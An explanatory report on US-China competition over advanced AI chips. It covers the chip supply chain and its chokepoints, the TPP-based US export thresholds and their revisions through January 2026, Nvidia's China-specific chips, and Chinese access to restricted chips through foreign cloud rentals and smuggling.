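# US-China competition over advanced AI chips, and the scenarios and fiction that explore a chip war

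## What an AI chip is and who controls the steps of making one

An AI chip is a processor that does the many parallel multiplications needed to train and run AI models. American companies design most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. It also restricts China's access to the machines that make such chips, and it has acted against Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. China has responded by subsidising its chip industry and limiting exports of minerals that chipmakers need.

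People often call this contest a chip war, a phrase the historian Chris Miller made common with his 2022 book *Chip War: The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology*. Here it means a conflict in which states use control over chips, chipmaking tools or their inputs to coerce others, with or without armed force, so export bans and naval blockades both count. Nearly everything that has happened since 2022 has been unarmed, but planners are already considering armed conflict. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) describes war games in the United States, China and Taiwan about the fate of TSMC's factories, and a proposal in a US Army journal to bomb them if China invaded Taiwan.

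Washington gives two reasons for its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces them, justified the October 2022 rules by China's military use of advanced computing, for example in weapons design. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set the wider goal of American dominance in AI, along with the aim of getting allied countries to build on American chips. Some observers never thought the military reason was the only one. *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI* (Toews, 2023) quotes the analyst Greg Allen, who described the 2022 policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". China's leaders call for self-reliance across the whole chip supply chain, while the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs China's own export controls, demands that Washington drop restrictions it regards as an abuse of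 national security. Beijing wants to buy the best foreign chips and also to stop needing them, and these goals sometimes conflict.

### What the chip does

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Running the model mostly means multiplying the parameters by other numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor has a few dozen versatile cores. An AI chip is much less versatile, but it has thousands of small multipliers that work at the same time.

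A single AI chip is far too slow to train a large model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, roughly the size of Meta's largest Llama model of 2024, would therefore take 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, though in practice a training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 2,850 years to train the model, and 16,000 of them would need about 65 days.

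Running the finished model takes far less arithmetic per token, about two operations per parameter, but the work continues as long as people use it. The model also has to fit in the chips' memory. At one byte per parameter, those 400 billion parameters fill 400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing one copy takes all the memory of five chips, and answering questions requires more.

### Counting compute

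"Compute" is computing power for training or running AI. Chips differ a lot, so their compute is usually added up in H100-equivalents, named after the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments from the research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. For Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025 and counts them as 460,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over three quarters of an H100 each.

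These figures are specifications on paper, and a chip with slow memory or poor software does less useful work than its peak rate suggests. The shipment estimates are also imprecise, with Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges mostly spanning a factor of two. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies peak operations per second (in trillions) by the bit length of the operation.

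Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Ownership is more concentrated than use because AI developers rent much of their compute. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total. A country's compute share is its compute divided by the world's, or by the combined compute of the countries being compared.

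### One chip's path from software to data centre

The design of an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200, part of its Blackwell generation, begins in electronic design automation (EDA) software. Engineers describe in code what the circuit should do. The software then places billions of transistors, routes the wires between them, and checks the layout against the rules of the factory that will make the chip. Toews names three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, and calls all of them American. However, the German group Siemens bought Mentor in 2017, although the business is still based in Oregon, within reach of US export law.

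Nvidia, in California, designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. It has roughly 90% of the market for AI accelerators (another name for AI chips), according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026). Its share is lower when measured by compute. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts it at about 65.5% of the capacity that the big designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Google came second with 976,000 H100-equivalents out of some 4.5 million. Huawei, the only Chinese company in the ranking, shipped 132,000, about 3%. China's share of compute is larger than Huawei's 3% because Chinese companies also own and rent Nvidia chips.

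The factory turns the layout into a circuit through lithography. A machine projects the pattern onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, that has a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away or add material where the pattern requires it. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most layers on even the most advanced chips. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has about one-fourteenth the wavelength. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that the Dutch company ASML has 100% of the EUV market and about 83% of the lithography market as a whole. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make most of the rest. Much of the other chipmaking equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

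All these machines are in a fabrication plant, or fab. A company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs is a foundry, and TSMC is by far the largest. Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The numbers no longer correspond to any one measurement on the chip. TSMC makes the B200 on a process labelled "4 nm", which belongs to its 5 nm family. Epoch AI estimates that a 4 nm wafer costs about $18,500. TSMC gets dozens of usable AI dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from each one.

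TSMC's market share depends on which companies and chips are counted. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) puts TSMC at 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC of China. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC's share to be 44% for the year under a wider definition that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. For AI chips, the share of capacity at 5 nm and below is more relevant because the leading designers place their orders there. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share of that capacity at about 90%, with a range of 85% to 95%.

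The die then needs memory beside it. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole 80 gigabytes of memory. Its multipliers could do more than 20 trillion operations in that time, but they often sit idle because data arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows this gap. Its makers stack memory chips and connect them with thousands of vertical wires, so that much more data can move at once. Three companies sell nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung's share had more than doubled from 15% a year earlier.

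Packaging joins the logic dies and memory. In the B200, two large dies and eight stacks of HBM sit side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring. TSMC calls its version of this technique CoWoS, and virtually all high-end AI chips use it. Mistakes in packaging are expensive because a failed package can ruin good dies and good memory. The finished chip ships about ten weeks after the logic wafer is finished.

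Server makers then mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, and the American companies Dell and Supermicro also sell complete systems. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) puts the cost of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips at about $3.9 million and its power draw at 132 kilowatts. The last step, installation, is a construction job. Patel and Dean estimate that a data centre of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build and that chips make up 60–70% of its capital cost. The site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, had more than 5,000 people working on it.

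### Which steps are chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that so few suppliers can perform that their governments can order them to refuse a buyer who has nowhere else to go. A shortage alone does not make a chokepoint. Limited packaging capacity held back the whole industry in 2023 and 2024, including American customers, and TSMC relieved much of the pressure by expanding. According to Epoch AI, its CoWoS packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

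| Step | Main suppliers | Chokepoint against China? |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens (Germany, with its software base in the US) | Yes, for the most advanced designs |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (US); Huawei (China) | Partly: China has capable designers, but their chips still need a factory |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Yes, and the narrowest of all |
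| DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Partly: Chinese factories already own many of these machines |
| Fabrication at 5 nm and below | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Partly: Chinese packaging companies can do related work |
| Servers and installation | Many companies, Chinese ones among them | No |

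The leading suppliers of EUV machines, advanced fabrication and HBM are all foreign, so the US government often needs cooperation from the Dutch, South Korean or Taiwanese government, or a legal claim on American technology inside the foreign product. Miller writes of chips, in a line Toews quotes, that "no other facet of the economy is so dependent on so few firms."

A rich country cannot simply pay for a second TSMC, even though the cost is within a government's means. TSMC spent $20 billion on Fab 18, the plant in Taiwan where it made the H100, according to Toews, and in 2022 it planned to spend $40 billion on two fabs in Arizona. The AI business produces money on that scale. A B200 probably costs about $6,000 to make, You and colleagues estimate, while buyers paid more than $20,000 for the older and simpler H100. Patel and Dean calculate that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have covered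 three years of TSMC's capital spending.

The cost of making leading-edge chips can defeat a company that lacks customers. GlobalFoundries had the backing of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, but gave up on these chips in 2018 because, Toews writes, it could never sell enough of them to justify the investment. A state can cover such losses for as long as it likes, but it has much more trouble using money to speed up progress.

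Even TSMC, the company that knows best how to build a fab, takes years to do it. It broke ground in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, using a process it had already perfected in Taiwan. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that an EUV machine arrives more than a year after it is ordered, and that ASML set out to cut the time for building and testing one from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (2026) put the price of older production models at roughly €140–170 million, and that of the newest type, High-NA, which prints finer detail, at more than €350 million. ASML (2026) gave its capacity for the standard type as about 65 machines in 2026, with 30% more planned for 2027. In October it warned that even its planned supply would fall short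 of demand in 2027 and 2028, as Euronews reported in *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026). A newcomer would have to wait behind TSMC, Samsung and Intel, even if it were on good terms with every government involved.

Then the factory's engineers have to learn to make chips that work. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and Samsung's low yield is probably the best evidence that having the right equipment is not enough. Samsung buys the same EUV machines as TSMC, but when it began 3 nm production in 2022, its yield was between 10% and 20%, by the estimates Toews cites, while TSMC's was as high as 80%. Four years and one node later, Counterpoint Research still says better yield is the key to Samsung winning advanced orders.

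These chokepoints may not be permanent. Patel and Dean expect SMIC to catch up with TSMC eventually, and think Chinese toolmakers and memory companies may catch up with their foreign rivals too. They say AI chips lose their value in about three years, so a country that is behind in 2028 could start almost level in the early 2030s. They add that China already leads the world in making transformers, switchgear and most other things a data centre needs besides chips. They present this more as a set of questions than as a forecast, and foundry revenue gives it little support so far. TSMC's share of that revenue rose from 72% to 75% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while SMIC's stayed at 5%, although an AI boom that raises TSMC's prices would produce the same pattern even if SMIC were improving fast. Chinese companies have gained more ground in ordinary memory than in HBM. CXMT's share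 of the world market for DRAM, the working memory from which manufacturers build HBM, rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but Counterpoint Research's HBM ranking still includes no Chinese company.

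## How US rules decide which chips China may buy

China's shortage of advanced foundries and HBM would matter much less if its companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. US export rules restrict those sales but don't ban them outright. A company needs a licence from BIS before sending China a chip that exceeds certain limits. Anyone can calculate from a chip's specifications whether it exceeds them. But BIS has changed the limits several times since October 2022, and Nvidia has twice designed new products to stay within them.

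### Licences, presumptions and the Entity List

An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, depending largely on the policy that officials follow when they review the application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they presume neither outcome and weigh the chip, the buyer and the intended use. A presumption of approval favours the applicant. BIS can therefore close or reopen a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

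The US also restricts sales to particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. BIS added 143 names in 2025, not all of them Chinese, and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended that rule for a year.

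### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

An Nvidia chip can go from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to Shenzhen without entering the United States, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. Under the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a foreign-made item falls under US export law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where any essential equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. Every advanced fab uses American tools, so in practice every advanced AI chip meets this test.

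For AI chips, the rule then depends on the destination and the customer. In 2022 it covered chips going to China. The 2023 version added chips going to much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It also covered sales to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips were going, because a Chinese company could otherwise have had them delivered to a subsidiary in a third country. License applications for most of the added countries got a presumption of approval, unless the buyer was Chinese.

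The US rule can apply to goods made abroad with American technology. In June 2026 BIS fined Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software made by two of its German subsidiaries. Their plants used chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers derived from American technology, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS found that Bosch's small US export team lacked the expertise to handle the rule when it first appeared in 2020. The same reasoning can apply to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend processors risked breaking US export controls.

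BIS also expects foundries to look out for disguised orders. Under its 2023 guidance, a foundry that makes advanced chips for a Chinese company should treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign (the H100 has 80 billion). The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying its process's transistor density by the die area, and it need not count further if the result is below 50 billion. A January 2025 rule, still in force, added lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies, along with customer vetting and reporting duties.

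### The line of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first was a score of 4,800 or more on the measure now called TPP, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length. The second was a combined two-way speed of 600 gigabytes a second or more over the links through which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

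Multiplying by bit length prevents a seller from choosing a flattering precision. A typical AI chip does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so the product stays the same. BIS gives the example of 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which come to 4,800. BIS takes the performance figure from the highest claim in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, but counts only dense arithmetic. Nvidia's headline figures often assume sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the advertised speed.

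Nvidia's A100, its leading chip before the H100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had evidently set its limits to cover it. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same with the H100 to make the H800. Slower links hamper training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but engineers can reduce the effect by arranging the work so that less data has to move. The H800 kept the H100's full 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic speed, more than three times the 2022 limit.

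### The lines of October 2023

A year later BIS dropped the link test. In its place, as the National Law Review explains, came a second measure called performance density. BIS also gave the arithmetic measure its present name and a tidier formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second. The factor of 2 is there because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their brochures. If the brochure figure excludes sparsity, the result is the same as under the 2022 rule. Performance density is TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

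Lawyers at Baker McKenzie say the density rule is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip. If a designer cut an H100 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and four of them could do the arithmetic of the original. But each piece would be as dense as the full chip, and that density was now enough to restrict it. The designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to avoid the controls.

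| Category in the 2023 rule | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest control | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strictest control | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter control | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter control | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

For data-centre chips under the lighter control, an exporter could notify BIS and wait to hear whether it needed a licence. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS controlled these chips because they were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 needed no licence. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, and within months Nvidia had a version for China that scored about 4,700.

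Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, or 989.5 trillion without. Multiplying the figure without sparsity by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, and dividing that by the die's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP and density are the same. The B200 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia does not publish the area of the B200's two dies, but they total roughly 1,600 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 22.

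| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Under | Over |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Under | Under |
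| H200 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Over | Over |
| B200 | 1,800 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | Over | Over |

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the new limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the lighter control's limit of 2,400. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 must also have a density below 3.2, so it needs a die larger than 750 square millimetres. Lithography machines cannot normally print a die larger than 858 square millimetres. The H20's die measures 814 square millimetres, and the chip had nearly the highest TPP that a single-die data-centre chip could have without needing a licence.

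To comply with US export rules, Nvidia gave the H20 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100. The rules did not limit memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Running trained models depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was better than the banned H100 for some of the work Chinese companies most wanted to do, even though it was weak by the government's own measure.

### A rule for the whole world, and a letter about one chip

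In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers: close allies were largely exempt, the middle tier got a presumption of approval, and China and other rivals stayed under a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the weights (learned parameters) of some AI models and aimed to limit China's use of data centres abroad. It set import caps in TPP. A typical middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s.

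Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Miller & Chevalier noted that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026 because BIS had never formally removed it. That May, BIS had to remind exporters that the older controls on China still applied.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed, so officials had noticed that TPP didn't measure these. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and components it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to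 China.

Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Large orders never arrived, partly for geopolitical reasons and partly because Chinese competitors had improved. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives total revenue of $57 billion for that quarter, so the H20 contributed less than 0.1%. The government's 15% share would have come to about $7.5 million.

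### The rule of 15 January 2026

After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for this for months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into law on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS probably based the TPP limit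 more on AMD's chip than on Nvidia's. The B200 is well over both limits, so it remains subject to the presumption of denial.

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

- It tells BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States. It also reports the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and peak power use, and explains any changes since launch.
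- It certifies that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Its exports of the chip to China and Macau must stay at or below half of what it has shipped to American users since launch. The rule's introduction counts this in shipments and its legal text in TPP, but for a single model the two come to the same thing.
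- The chips must not go to military, military-intelligence or weapons users, or to listed parties, and none of these may use them remotely.
- The buyer describes its physical security and how it screens its own customers. The exporter also names any intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other countries.
- A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not cover, unless BIS agrees.
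- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from every shipment. It must have an American headquarters and no stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

BIS expected 100 more applications a year as a result, and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each, which seems low.

The condition on foundry capacity is awkward for Nvidia because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes. While Blackwell is in short supply, it is hard to argue that making H200s takes no capacity away from it. Read literally, the condition on weights would forbid Alibaba, which rents out computing power, to publish the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s, as it has done with many of its Qwen models. The laboratory can confirm that a chip matches the exporter's description, but most of the other conditions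 depend on what the buyer promises to do in China, where American officials cannot easily check. A separate US rule of November 2026 deals with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so H200s made in Taiwan have to go through the United States first. This route allows for the American laboratory test and lets the government collect a tariff. AsiaOne reports a rate of 25% on eligible chips entering the country on their way to China. Taxing imports avoids the US Constitution's ban on export taxes, which had made the 15% revenue share legally doubtful.

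In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

### What Nvidia sold

Washington approved ten Chinese companies as H200 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. Nvidia had assumed no such sales in its forecast, but they made up only 2% of its $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter. China had accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2025.

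On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its next forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The most likely reason is Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports, which were meant to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Chinese approval to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

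These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s, which is consistent with several buyers getting 10,000 each. But the 600,000 reported in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion. Most of them must therefore come from sales in other quarters or sales Nvidia had not yet recorded. If the reported number is right, the stockpile holds more computing power than all the Ascend 910C chips that Epoch AI attributed to Huawei for 2025. US rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so under those rules the chips were already in China.

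### A fixed line or a moving one

Nvidia designed the A800, the H800 and the H20 to fall just below published limits, which broke no rule. Any fixed limit encourages this because engineers know exactly what they may sell. The best chip under a limit will also tend to be strong in whatever the limit does not cover. The 2022 limits allowed fast arithmetic if the links between chips were slow, and the 2023 limits did not cover memory.

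The January 2026 rule is better designed in this respect. It adds a limit on memory bandwidth and caps exports of a chip to China at half of the chip's American sales. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its quota is zero. A side effect is that as American customers move on to newer chips and buy fewer H200s, the number that Nvidia may send to China stops growing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can instead keep changing the limits, but this causes other problems. After the 2022 rule, companies asked for more notice of changes. BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the goods it was about to restrict. It allowed about 30 days for most of the 2023 changes, and then told Nvidia within a week to apply the new limits to its data-centre chips at once. The short notice made stockpiling harder, but it also meant that Nvidia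 could lose the market for a chip between designing and delivering it, as happened with the H20. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, said in November 2026 that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Even a fixed limit leaves China further behind as chips improve. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin systems, while the chip Washington had approved for China was still the H200, which is two generations older. If BIS wants China to stay a certain distance behind, it has to keep raising the limits and decide each time how large the gap should be. Chip designers would have to guess those limits years in advance.

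## How Chinese companies reach restricted chips abroad, and the 2026 rule against it

The limits on TPP and memory speed apply when someone sends a chip to China or to a Chinese-owned company. Chinese companies have found two ways around them. One is remote access, or renting, in which a foreign company buys the chips, installs them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Japan, and sells a Chinese customer time on them over the internet. The other is diversion, in which chips leave the factory legally and then move to a user or country that the rules exclude. Diversion has been illegal throughout, but renting was legal until 19 November 2026, when the United States began to require licences for chips that serve large Chinese customers abroad.

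### Why renting was legal

US export controls cover the movement of goods, software and technology, but a company can use a rented chip remotely without the chip moving. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside its regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After October 2023, a Chinese company needed a licence to own H100s through a subsidiary in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them all to that Chinese company.

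TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore who called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the rules. The Diffusion Rule would have stopped it, but Washington never enforced the rule.

By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Semafor reported that the servers used H20s, while TechSpot described A100- and H100-class chips. TechSpot's version is more plausible, since Nvidia made the H20 for China and an operator in Malaysia could buy much better chips.

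The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. The deal works out to $80,000 per chip and provides the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s. Chinese customers have also reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. Besides consumer internet companies, at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

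BIS started mapping these rentals in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, links the review to the Chinese company Moonshot's model Kimi K3, which had drawn attention to the practice. In early November, Nvidia reportedly set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese use, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

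### Smuggling

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. They had used false paperwork to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In 2026 prosecutors alleged a bigger scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Supermicro.

In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for evidence of chip diversion. The study describes chips that Chinese universities acquired, shipments that passed through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. Kondi concludes only that these routes "likely" supply Chinese users, since such records rarely show where a particular chip was finally installed.

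Direct sightings of restricted chips are rare, and the numbers are small. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that Lava, an Israeli security company, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, enough for about four servers, through monitoring systems linked to the network of the state-owned China Telecom. The B300 is a newer relative of the B200. Nvidia replied that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

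Prices may be more informative. In late November 2026, sellers in China were openly offering B300 servers for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). Two and a half weeks earlier, Downing had given a black-market price of $2.8 million. Such premiums mean that the chips are available but supply falls far short of demand. At eight chips to a server, $3.4 million is $425,000 a chip, more than five times what Tencent agreed to pay per chip in Japan. Tencent has to return its chips when the contract ends, but a company that could rent legally still had little reason to pay smugglers' prices.

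### How much compute is involved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, close to the bottom of the range, and the rest is inferred from smuggling that went undetected. The median would be about a third of China's total compute, but only about 3% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold worldwide. Nvidia would therefore be roughly right to call smuggling a very small part of its own business.

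Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher figure in *No Red Flags*, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If these were all Blackwell chips in the kind of rack described earlier, which uses about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, there would be about 820,000 of them, equivalent to 1.9 million H100s. If they were all H100s, there would be about 1.2 million. The 1.5-gigawatt figure runs to late 2026, so it could be consistent with Epoch AI's.

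Part of their evidence is public. China's customs records show 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The main reason is that China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it ships the product, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia is recorded as Taiwanese by China but as an export to Malaysia by Taiwan. The same customs code covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in these statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026, enough for about 220,000 chips at $400,000 a server. Customs data can't be used to tell which of those chips had licences, though, and Nanos and colleagues also rely on private sources for their total.

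Rented compute is even harder to count because operators didn't have to report it to BIS until November 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets an upper bound of 9 million H100-equivalents, based on the cloud capacity left after American labs had rented theirs. Adding up reported deals gave about 670,000, and King thinks the true number is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk got about 1 million from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs.

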